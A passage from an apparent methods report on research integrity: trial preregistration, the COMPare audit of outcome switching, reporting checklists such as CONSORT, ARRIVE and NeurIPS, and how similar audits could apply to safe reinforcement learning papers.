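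Two explanations for the fall in positive results remained after Kaplan and Irvin's checks. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The table also shows that the later papers were better reported in general, which is a third possible explanation. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

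Their most suggestive evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome after seeing the data, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. This shows that researchers had the opportunity to switch outcomes, but it is unknown whether those who ran the earlier trials did so.

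Comparisons between registered and unregistered trials from the same years rule out differences in date as an explanation, and they show a much smaller effect. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, examined randomised trials published in December 2012 and found little evidence that registered trials had positive results less often. In a sample of acupuncture trials, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reports significant primary results for 53% of registered and 56% of unregistered trials. Researchers who register may differ from those who don't, for example by running larger trials that detect more real effects, and this could hide a benefit of registration. Still, an effect strong enough to cut the share of positive results from 57% to 8% should be at least partly visible in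 these comparisons.

Registered heart trials can also succeed often. Among large ones with known results, *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* counts 30 of 55 industry-funded trials as positive, compared with seven of 28 others. That count includes trials designed only to show that a treatment was no worse than the alternative, which is easier. Even so, the NHLBI's 8% can't be used to predict the effect of registration elsewhere. Registration may well have contributed to the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but nobody can say how much.

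### Registered Reports

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a Registered Report. A journal sends the introduction, methods and analysis plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. A second review checks only whether the researchers followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* points out that this demands more than trial registration, since researchers must justify their sample size and their rules for excluding data. Registration makes a disappointing study visible, but a journal can still reject it because of its result, which a Registered Report prevents. The format is weaker in one respect, because the journal may keep the plan private, while a trial registration is always public.

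Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Researchers chose whether to write a Registered Report or a standard paper, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. A promise to publish failures is much more useful to a team that doubts its hypothesis, or wants to repeat someone else's disputed finding, than to one that expects a clear success. Some of the gap would then exist even if every author of a standard paper had reported everything honestly. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched Registered Reports closely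 with standard papers, which removes some of the differences, but nobody can match papers on how confident their authors were at the start.

The 96% is suspicious even without a comparison group. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 80% of results would be positive without selective reporting. Selective publication could produce the rest, but it would have to be severe. If 44% of ordinary studies had positive results and journals published all of them, journals could publish only about one in 30 negative results to reach 96%. Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. This arithmetic supports them, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of hypotheses.

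### How many trials register in advance

Two decades after the editors' announcement, about half of trials are registered in advance. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 randomised trials published in 2024 across all medical specialties. They counted a trial as registered in advance if its researchers submitted the registration before the study or recruitment started, or less than 30 days afterwards. Sixty-nine trials (53%, 95% interval 44% to 62%) met this definition.

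Of the other 61 papers, 28 did not mention registration, four said there was none, and two gave the registration number of a different trial. The trials in the remaining 27 were registered late, typically by 632 days, which was long enough for many researchers to have seen some of their data. An entry on the register is therefore weak evidence until someone compares its date with the start of the trial.

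In an older analysis of trials published between 2005 and 2017, 21% had been registered in advance. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two studies used different samples and methods. Registration also helps only if researchers report the outcome they registered. Cristea and colleagues found no substantive discrepancy in 37 of the 69 trials, and those 37 trials were 28% of the whole sample.

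### The conditions that registration relied on

Safe RL only partly shares the conditions under which registration spread in medicine. Large medical trials are few, slow and expensive. The 25 later NHLBI trials typically took eight years from first funding to publication, and no team could afford to run such a trial privately, look at the result and then register it as new. In simulation, a team could do this easily. On CRAX's robot-arm task, it could train 20 seeds in an afternoon and register the experiment as a plan that evening. The time stamp would be genuine, but nobody outside the team could tell that the results already existed. Registration dates would be stronger evidence for experiments on physical robots, or for comparisons as slow to run as the vision–language driving study. Because simulations are quick and inexpensive to run, an outsider with the code can repeat the whole experiment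 on new seeds, a check that medicine lacks.

Ethics review gave medicine a convenient point at which to register trials. A committee outside the research team must approve a trial before it starts, so a written protocol already exists, and the journal editors made the committee's approval one of their 20 registration fields. Experiments on simulated robots involve no patients, and researchers can start training without showing anyone a plan. Experiments with real robots near people may need approval, but they make up little of the benchmark literature.

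Safe RL researchers also have no legal duty to register experiments, such as a comparison between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The American registration laws cover trials of drugs and other medical products. In medicine, the law was not the only pressure to register trials. Journals began requiring registration two years before the 2007 act, and the FDA has issued few formal notices of noncompliance.

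Safe RL comes closest to meeting the condition that someone has the power to refuse papers. A handful of large conferences publish much of the best-known work in machine learning, and their organisers could require a dated plan for any paper that claims one method is safer than another. They could exempt papers that only introduce an idea, as the medical editors exempted early trials. The rule would have less force than in medicine, because machine learning researchers read and cite papers online before any conference accepts them. The organisers would also have to check the dates. Of the 60 trials in Cristea and colleagues' sample that had not been registered in advance, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions required it.

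## The COMPare audit of outcome switching in medical trials

A plan dated before a trial starts protects readers only if someone compares it with the finished paper. In autumn 2015, a team at the University of Oxford did this for every randomised trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Whenever a paper did not match its plan, they sent the journal a correction letter for publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes what they found and how the editors reacted.

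The journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were on the public list of journals that endorse CONSORT, a checklist under which authors should define their planned outcomes and declare, with reasons, any changes to them after the trial began.

### How the auditors worked

For each trial, a researcher first looked for a protocol (the full written plan) dated before the trial began. A later protocol was acceptable if it had a log of changes that let the researcher work out the original outcomes. If neither was public, the researcher used the last version of the trial's registry entry from before the trial began. Trialists can edit an entry at any time, but the registry keeps the old versions.

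The researcher entered every planned outcome in a data sheet, then searched the paper and its appendices for each one. The wording did not have to match the plan's. Some outcomes were missing, and some had moved from primary to secondary. The researcher also listed outcomes that were in the paper but not in the plan. A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior academic then repeated the whole extraction. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

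The auditors counted a change as correctly reported if the authors declared it in the paper, whatever the reason. A team could therefore replace its primary outcome halfway through the trial and pass, as long as it declared the change.

The letters followed a template that reported the discrepancies and the breach of CONSORT without commenting on motives. The team put every data sheet online so that trialists and editors could challenge the coding.

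### Fifty-eight letters

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
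| NEJM | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The differences between journals rest on small numbers. The *BMJ*'s 25%, for instance, is one primary outcome out of four.

The auditors found 756 discrepancies. Authors had added 365 outcomes without saying so, and had left out or moved 368 planned secondary outcomes. Only 23 discrepancies involved planned primary outcomes, of which 19 were missing and four were reported as secondary.

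The 87% figure is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem was. The average trial had about 14 planned outcomes. If authors had a 95% chance of reporting each one correctly, independently of the others, about half of all trials would still contain at least one error. A better measure of serious misreporting is the 13 trials (19.4%) in which a planned primary outcome did not appear anywhere in the paper.

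Goldacre and colleagues followed the same rule by declaring two outcomes that they added near the end of the project and that were not in their own protocol. The first was the share of trials with a public protocol, which they added because some editors had called protocols more reliable than registries. Of the 67 trials, 29 had one. The second was the share of trials with any discrepancy in a primary outcome, which they added for comparison with earlier audits. Their figure for this, the 19.4%, covers less than that description because it excludes primary outcomes that trial authors reported as secondary.

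The COMPare team knows of two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies, a rate of 0.26%. The true rate could be higher, because this counts only errors that somebody pointed out and most of the trialists never took part in a published exchange. However, at least three people had checked each outcome.

### The replies, and how well they hold up

*JAMA* and *NEJM* published none of the 31 letters COMPare sent them. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted, although it gives readers only two weeks to submit a letter about a paper. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted the letters they received online immediately. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the trialists' replies. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters. Eight of those teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and one trial received a correction. Three teams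 thought their mistake was failing to update the register afterwards, but doing so would have hidden the discrepancy. In both papers the auditors were assessing replies to their own criticism, so their verdicts are not independent.

*NEJM*'s editors wrote that they and their reviewers use judgement about which data to include, and that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They also cited a lack of space, as did the editors of *JAMA*. The 22 *NEJM* trials had 404 planned secondary outcomes, or about 18 each, which is more than a short paper can discuss. But the auditors accepted results in an appendix, so a supplementary table would have been enough. Some authors had room to report outcomes they had not planned. One team in *The Lancet* blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper included 16 unplanned outcomes.

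The *Annals* editors argued that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be badly chosen. That is true, and CONSORT lets authors change an outcome if they report the change and explain why. Without that explanation, readers can't distinguish a sensible correction from a change made because of the results.

Journals cause some of the additions. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed 258 recent trial authors. Editors or reviewers had asked 94 of them (36%) for additional analyses, and most complied, often to avoid rejection. In 72 of the 94 cases, the published paper did not mark the analyses as unplanned. Only eight authors reported a request to change or clarify the primary outcome. The response rate was 29%, so these proportions are rough.

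A second defence was that the discrepancies did not affect the main result. The *Annals* editors said this after reviewing the trials in their journal. The PATHWAY-2 team, which compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure, pointed to the overwhelming superiority of the winning drug. Both groups may be right about their own trials, because COMPare measured compliance with a reporting rule and did not test whether any change altered a conclusion.

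*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 earlier audits. Eight of them examined whether changes to primary outcomes helped to produce statistically significant results. In the median audit of those eight, half of the changes did. Jones and colleagues think the real share is higher, because the auditors often couldn't tell whether a change had helped. So an assurance that nothing important changed is not enough when readers can't see the missing results.

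The PATHWAY-2 researchers had a stronger argument about timing. They said they had fixed their outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which drug. Until then, nobody can pick the outcome on which a favoured drug looks best. COMPare, like CONSORT, used the start of the trial as its cut-off, which is stricter than preventing this kind of bias requires. But the trial's registry entries from February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and neither list matched the protocol of June 2015, so outsiders could not tell which plan applied. Safe RL has no stage like unblinding, because researchers can watch return and cost throughout training.

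Several editors dismissed registry entries as vague or out of date, and they were partly right. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) checked 538 outcomes registered in advance and found complete definitions for only 12.8%. Many entries did not make clear, for example, whether the researchers would analyse a score as a number or as a category such as "improved".

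The *Annals* editors preferred protocols, but none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One paper said its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication. Lewis linked this change to COMPare's findings in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, but the journal told reporters that it had planned the change before COMPare raised its concerns.

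The trialists' best objections concerned what counts as an undeclared outcome. One *BMJ* trial measured depression and anxiety at seven points over two years. Its authors had not named the time points in advance, but they reported all of them rather than picking a favourable one. COMPare followed CONSORT in treating each time point as a separate outcome, and counted 21 undeclared ones. The *BMJ*'s three trials had 25 undeclared additions in total, so this trial accounts for most of the journal's rate, the highest in the table.

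The registry entry for REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression, listed 11 secondary outcomes, three of which were missing from the *BMJ* paper. In *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting*, the trial's researchers pointed to a longer public report with a chapter on changes to the protocol. Drysdale, Goldacre and Heneghan (2016) had argued in *Changes to pre-specified outcomes must be declared and explained* that the explanation belongs in the published trial report, and the *BMJ* issued a correction. The auditors had a point, because most doctors will read only the journal article. Still, COMPare's totals do not separate information researchers withheld from information they published elsewhere.

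### Larger samples and edited registry entries

COMPare's sample is narrow, covering six weeks of five famous journals. In the median audit that Jones and colleagues reviewed, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. That figure is not comparable with Goldacre and colleagues' own 19.4%, which they describe as lower than in earlier work, because the 31% includes primary outcomes that authors added, moved or measured at a different time, as well as missing ones.

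The result also depends on which version of the registry entry the auditors use. The median was 26% in the 18 of 27 audits that used the current entry, and 41% in the six that used the outcomes researchers had registered before enrolling patients. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the entry to match the paper.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) found a similar average. Its meta-analysis put the share of studies with a primary-outcome discrepancy between 29% and 37%. Individual audits varied so much that the expected range for a new one was 10% to 68%. Of the teams behind the 89 articles in the review, only COMPare's had tried to get the discrepancies corrected.

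In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) downloaded every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. They compared the entries at four points: the start of the trial, its completion, the publication of the results, and the latest version. The primary outcome changed after the start in 393 trials (23%). In 142 (8%) the change was major, meaning that the researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 36 trials, a major change came after the results were published.

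For a random sample of 292 trials, they also read the papers. In 120 (41%), the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the latest registry entry. In another 41 (14%), the two matched, but only because the entry had been changed. An auditor who checked only the latest entry would have missed these 41, a quarter of all the trials with a change. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned the change.

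The total of 55% of trials is high partly because Holst and colleagues also counted small changes, such as adding detail to a vague definition; 23% of trials had major changes. The raters often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its entry, and settled these cases by discussion. Using a broad definition of change had an even clearer effect in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, where 51 of 54 trials had a substantive change but the most common kind was a clarified or more specific definition.

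Language models have made this work much faster. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the registry entry from the start of each of 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs with the final version. The model found a changed primary outcome in 11,078 trials (40.7%). They tested it on 100 hand-labelled records using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed changes and false alarms. The model scored 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and 0.67 for modified ones. Modifications were by far the most common change it found, so the total depends mostly on the type of change it detected least accurately.

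For industry-funded trials, the model's figure of 48% is almost the same as the 47% that Holst and colleagues found by hand. For other trials, the model's figure was 33%, compared with 14% in the German sample. Different samples, different definitions or errors by the model could explain that gap. Bulovic and colleagues compared registry versions only with each other, so their audit doesn't cover what the published papers reported.

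Ying and colleagues report better accuracy with a method that first breaks each outcome into parts, such as the measuring instrument and the time point. On 150 trials, it found 97% of the changed outcomes, and 95% of the changes it reported were real. With GPT-4o, it took 96 seconds and cost about 30 cents per trial, so checking all 27,227 trials would cost about $8,000. A person still needed 27 minutes per trial to evaluate the model's answers. This method also compares records on the register, not journal articles.

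Finding discrepancies after publication rarely leads to a correction, so some researchers have tried to catch them earlier. According to the 2023 meta-analysis, a trial that sent registry information to peer reviewers did not reduce discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* (2022), a feasibility study, describes a more demanding approach in which one reviewer is assigned to compare the manuscript with its registration. Authors fixed most of the problems these reviewers raised in 21 manuscripts. The study had no control group, so it shows that journals can carry out this kind of review, but not how much it helps.

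### What an audit of safe RL could compare

No published audit appears to compare safe RL papers with earlier records of the same experiments. Reviews of the field, such as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), cover its methods, theory and applications. In the reanalysis described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues tested published rankings in ordinary reinforcement learning but did not examine what the researchers had planned. Most safe RL papers have no protocol, so an auditor would have to reconstruct the plan from other sources.

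Benchmark defaults are the most widely available substitute. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks and default settings, for example, existed before the experiments in later papers. An auditor could list every departure from these defaults and check whether the paper declares it. *SB-TRPO* would pass on its cost limit of 0 because the paper states the change.

Missing tasks deserve particular attention because they can hide a method's losses. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning on any of Safety Gym's 18 tasks. The new method will then lead on six or more tasks 95% of the time, and authors who report only six of those can show a win on every task. But the benchmark's default set of tasks doesn't commit authors to running all 18. They may choose six in advance because they lack the resources to run the full set, and the benchmark alone can't show when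 they chose.

Preprint servers keep dated copies, so an auditor can detect some changes, such as a task, baseline or metric that disappeared between the first version and the published one. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* followed 87 trials through registry entries, preprints and journal articles, and found that 13 of 53 preprints did not name a specific primary outcome.

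Safe RL papers seldom name a primary outcome, so auditors would need a rule for identifying it. When a trial paper's primary outcome was unclear, Holst and colleagues used the outcome from the sample-size calculation or, failing that, the first one in the abstract. The equivalent for safe RL could be the measurement behind the first safety claim in the abstract.

Authors may also have changed the paper because reviewers asked them to. *Selective reporting in clinical trials* (Weston, Dwan and colleagues, 2015) used reviewers' comments and authors' replies at the *BMJ* to find the reasons for discrepancies. Some machine learning conferences publish their reviews and authors' replies, so auditors could do the same without special access. The main weakness of preprints is that authors write even the first version after seeing results.

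Code history can go back further. Version-control programs such as Git save successive versions of the code, including the configuration files that set the tasks, seeds, cost limit and hyperparameters. An auditor might find that the authors set up eight tasks but reported six, adjusted their own method 40 times but never adjusted the baseline, or changed the script that calculates the main metric a week before submission. However, authors can rewrite a Git history, and the dates come from their own computers. If they upload only the finished code, there is no history to read, but an auditor can still check whether the code matches the paper.

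Run logs are the most informative source. Experiment-tracking software can record the start time, settings, seed and results of every training run, including failed ones. In the earlier example of a researcher who tried five settings and reported the lowest cost, only a run log would be certain to show the other four. Logs can also expose missing seeds. If a paper reports five runs with seeds 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8, an auditor should ask what happened to seeds 2, 3, 5 and 6, which may have crashed or given bad results. But research groups usually keep their logs private, and they can delete runs before sharing them.

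An audit sheet for an invented paper might look like this, using COMPare's rule that a declared change is correct:

| Item | Earlier record | Published paper | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Benchmark default: 25 | 40, with a reason | Declared change, correct |
| Main safety metric | First preprint: mean episodic cost | Share of episodes within the limit, no explanation | Undeclared switch |
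| Tasks | Code history: eight | Six, no mention of the others | Two undeclared omissions |
| Seeds | Run log: ten per method | Five per method, no explanation | Undeclared omission |
| Baseline settings | Final code: library defaults | "Tuned for each task" | Paper contradicts code |

To avoid picking easy targets, the auditors should include every safe RL paper from chosen conferences in a given year. Two people should code each paper independently and publish their sheets. They should report changes of primary metric separately from minor omissions, so that small faults alone don't produce a figure like COMPare's 87%. If each paper took as long as a COMPare trial, 100 papers would take between 100 and 700 hours, not counting the second coder's time.

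Software could do part of the search. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, describe a program that finds matching passages in a registration and a paper, uses a language model to judge whether they agree, and shows the user the original text. They say the same workflow can compare a paper's description of an analysis with its code. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests how well language models can list discrepancies between papers and code.

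Such tools are prone to false alarms because a paper describes a method in far less detail than the code does. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language-model agents tend to read too much into this difference and report discrepancies that are not real. Its system adds steps to filter these out. A person would still have to confirm each discrepancy before anyone accused an author of switching metrics.

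Even a careful audit would miss some of the switching. Researchers can try a metric, dislike the result and drop it before they write a preprint or save any code. A paper with no discrepancies may come from a team that followed its plan or from one that left no records. Authors who publish complete logs would look worse than authors who publish nothing, because auditors would have more to compare. The audit should therefore first report how many papers have each kind of record, as COMPare did for protocols, and then compare discrepancy rates only among papers with the same kinds of records.

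## Do reporting checklists change what authors report?

The easiest remedy for undeclared changes and missing results is a reporting checklist, which authors fill in and submit with their manuscript. All five journals in the COMPare audit endorsed the CONSORT checklist, yet most of the audited trials breached it, so a journal's endorsement doesn't guarantee compliance. A checklist could still improve reporting, and researchers can test this by experiment.

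### A randomised trial with 1,689 manuscripts

ARRIVE, published in 2010, is the equivalent of CONSORT for experiments on live animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether authors report more when a journal asks them for a completed ARRIVE checklist. The trial, IICARus, covered animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. A computer program assigned 845 manuscripts to the checklist group and 844 to a control group, which the journal handled as usual.

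Authors in the checklist group received an email saying that review could not go ahead until they had completed the checklist and given the page where they addressed each item. The journal still sent a manuscript to review if its authors ignored a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group the papers came from, scored each paper on 100 questions that made up ARRIVE's 38 subitems. A third assessor settled disagreements. The primary outcome was the share of papers that met every subitem.

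| Reported in the paper | Control | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 subitems | 0% | 0% |
| Living conditions, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether animals went into groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether assessors knew the animals' groups | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals the researchers excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How the researchers chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
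| Definition of primary and secondary outcomes | 1.8% | 3.0% |

No paper in either group met all 38 subitems. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem. After correction for testing 38 subitems, only the improvement in the reporting of living conditions was statistically significant.

The trial could have missed smaller benefits, because Hair and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem. The gain in reporting random assignment may be real, since an unadjusted 95% interval calculated from the published counts runs from about 5 to 20 percentage points, but this comparison was exploratory. The last row is the most relevant to outcome switching. Even in the checklist group, 97% of papers did not define their primary and secondary outcomes, so an auditor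 would have had nothing to compare with a plan.

Hair and colleagues think the request had so little effect because nobody checked the answers. Of the 332 papers, 301 came with a completed checklist, and those papers did no better than the group as a whole, so refusal to fill in the form can't explain the result. Many authors must have given page numbers for items that their papers did not fully report.

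The length and wording of the checklist may also have contributed. On one question, about the unit of analysis, the trained assessors agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance, so authors may not have known what it required either. Hair and colleagues recommend fewer items and suggest that submission may be too late to ask authors to complete a checklist. By then authors can still add details such as the animals' diet, but they can no longer blind the people assessing the experiment's outcomes.

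IICARus therefore tested a weak use of a checklist. Hair and colleagues cite evidence for stronger uses, including an earlier randomised trial in which manuscripts improved after peer reviewers checked them against reporting guidelines. Reporting also improved at the *Nature* journals after they made a checklist compulsory and had editors help enforce it, although the studies of that change compared papers from before and after it, without random assignment. Checking takes staff time, and even the unchecked request in IICARus raised the median time a manuscript spent in the journal's office from six days to nine.

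### Why endorsement looks more effective

The evidence for CONSORT seems much more favourable. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures. For example, papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain how the researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden from the staff enrolling patients (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of papers in other journals explained this, about 54% would in endorsing journals.

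A count such as 25 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it ignores the size of each difference and because measures taken from the same papers tend to rise and fall together. In IICARus, the checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 subitems, worse on six and the same on three, but the typical paper gained only about one subitem. Only five of Turner and colleagues' 27 differences were significant at the 1% level, and one of those was no longer significant when they excluded evaluations that did not fit their definition of endorsement.

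The bigger weakness is that none of the 50 evaluations assigned journals or papers at random. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, more statistical reviewers or more experienced authors, and any of these could produce better reports without a checklist. Reporting also improved over time for other reasons, which affects comparisons of the same journal before and after endorsement. IICARus chose at random which authors received the request, so the two groups differed systematically only in that respect, and the study is much better evidence of cause and effect. Three of the CONSORT review's five authors declared that they also lead the group that develops CONSORT.

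The two results can both be true. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors. *PLOS ONE* already recommended ARRIVE in the same way, so by that standard both groups in IICARus were submitting to an endorsing journal. The trial measured what an individual request adds to a general recommendation, and could not measure whether years of recommendations had changed what researchers in the field expect of a paper.

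### What CONSORT has required since 2025

The latest revision of CONSORT addresses several of the problems that COMPare found. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out 30 items after surveying 317 people, mostly methodologists, trial researchers and clinicians, and holding a two-day meeting of 30 experts. They acknowledge that nobody can prove that endorsing CONSORT improves reporting.

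The revised item on changes requires authors to report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. It now explicitly includes unplanned outcomes and analyses, so an author who completes the new checklist honestly would have to declare the kind of additions that COMPare found.

Authors must also state where readers can find the protocol and, for the first time, the statistical analysis plan. The plan matters because the same outcome can be analysed in several ways. But authors can name a place where readers must apply for access, as with the protocol that Gilead Sciences refused to give COMPare. A new item covers access to the participants' data and the statistical code.

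For each primary and secondary outcome, authors now give the number of participants analysed and the number with data at each time point. If a trial enrolled 400 patients but analysed 310, reporting only an average no longer satisfies the checklist. In safe RL, the equivalent would be the number of seeds the researchers started and the number included in each average in the results table.

### Checklists in machine learning

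Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, drew up a reproducibility checklist for machine learning that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, used in 2019. Version 1.2 has 17 questions: three about the algorithm, three about theoretical claims and 11 about experiments. Pineau and colleagues later reported that about three quarters of the papers accepted that year came with code, up from less than half the year before. NeurIPS had also introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the rise can't be credited to the checklist alone.

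Later figures have the same problem. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in *Reproducibility* that the number of NeurIPS papers mentioning GitHub, a website for sharing code, rose between 2019 and 2024. The most notable change came in 2021, when the conference opened a track for datasets and benchmarks. They call the count an imperfect measure, and many papers still mentioned no code.

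By 2025, NeurIPS was rejecting papers that came without its checklist, though authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. One question was whether the paper's error bars were "suitably and correctly defined", and NeurIPS told authors to name the source of variation behind them, such as different starting weights. Another covered hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". The guidance on computing resources may be the most useful for exposing selective reporting, because it says authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. In the earlier example of five settings tried and one reported, an honest answer would reveal that there were other runs.

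REFORMS, a 32-question checklist from 2024, is for researchers in other sciences who use machine learning as a tool. It covers problems such as test data leaking into training, which matter less when a simulator can generate new test episodes.

No one appears to have tested any of these checklists in a randomised trial like IICARus. A large conference could run one that measures a single outcome, such as whether a paper gives the number of tuning runs for every method. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of papers that do so would take about 90 papers per group. Hair and colleagues needed 200 for a rise of that size because they had to correct for 38 comparisons.

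### A completed checklist in safe RL

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) printed their answers to all 17 questions of version 1.2 in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*. Their method, SPACE, speeds up learning using an existing policy, such as one trained on recordings of a human driver, even if that policy violates the constraints. Each update changes the agent's policy to increase reward, moves it towards the existing policy, and then moves it to the closest policy predicted to meet the constraints. They compared SPACE with five other methods on five kinds of task, including car racing and traffic control, and reported ten times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward on average.

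They answered "yes" to 15 questions and "not applicable" to the other two. These five answers bear most directly on the problems described in earlier sections:

| Subject of the question | Answer | What readers can find in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded data | Not applicable, since the data come from simulators | The answer does not cover discarded training runs |
| Range of hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | Yes, with five randomly selected seeds | Final values and a mention of grid search, but not the ranges |
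| Exact number of evaluation runs | Yes, in the implementation details | Five runs, given in the graph captions instead |
| Definition of the measures | Yes | Definitions of reward and cost, but not of the headline averages |
| Error bars | Yes | Standard deviation over five runs on the main graphs |

Readers learn from the checklist answers that each curve is an average of five runs and that the shading is a standard deviation, so they can work out a margin of error. But the answer on error bars is a plain "yes", and the graphs that compare reward with the total cost during training have none.

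Seed selection would be much harder to detect. There is no sign that Yang and colleagues discarded any runs, but a team that trained ten agents and kept the best five could also have written that it used five seeds. As calculated earlier, keeping only the best runs can bring an unsafe method under the limit. The question about excluded data could reveal the discarded runs, but only if authors count them as data. Yang and colleagues said the question did not apply because their data came from simulators, and most safe RL researchers could give the same reason.

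Yang and colleagues answer "yes" to the checklist question about hyperparameters, but the statement that follows is about seeds. In the main text, they report using a grid search but don't give the range of values or the number of runs for each method. For the four rival methods that also imitate the existing policy, they set the weight on imitation to 1 in every experiment. For SPACE, they tried three starting values of a comparable setting on two tasks and found little difference.

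Yang and colleagues also tried two mathematical versions of SPACE's policy update steps and used whichever did better on each task. Three of the competing methods involve a similar step, but the paper does not make clear whether the better version was also chosen for each of them. The advantage from luck is probably small, since under the earlier assumptions, picking the better of two identical settings with five seeds each lowers the reported cost by about 2. Yang and colleagues plot both versions of SPACE in an appendix, which is better disclosure than their checklist answer.

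The first question on the checklist is whether the paper clearly describes all the algorithms. The paper answers "yes" and refers readers to its description of SPACE, but its description of two of the baselines is inconsistent. Both are supposed to imitate the existing policy less and less as training goes on. At each update, the published formula raises the imitation weight to a power between 0 and 1. The stated starting weight is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the weight would never fall. Either the formula or the stated weight must be wrong, and readers would need to examine the code to find out whether the comparison was fair.

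Authors could change their metric or their choice of tasks without changing any of the 17 answers. The checklist covers whether authors define their measures, but not when they chose them or what else they tried. The main graph in the paper shows three tasks, which Yang and colleagues selected as the more challenging ones, and SPACE does best on them. In the appendix, two of the other methods do as well as SPACE or slightly better on the point-robot and ant tasks. The abstract nevertheless describes SPACE as consistently better than the other methods. All of this is in the published paper, but the checklist doesn't direct readers to it.

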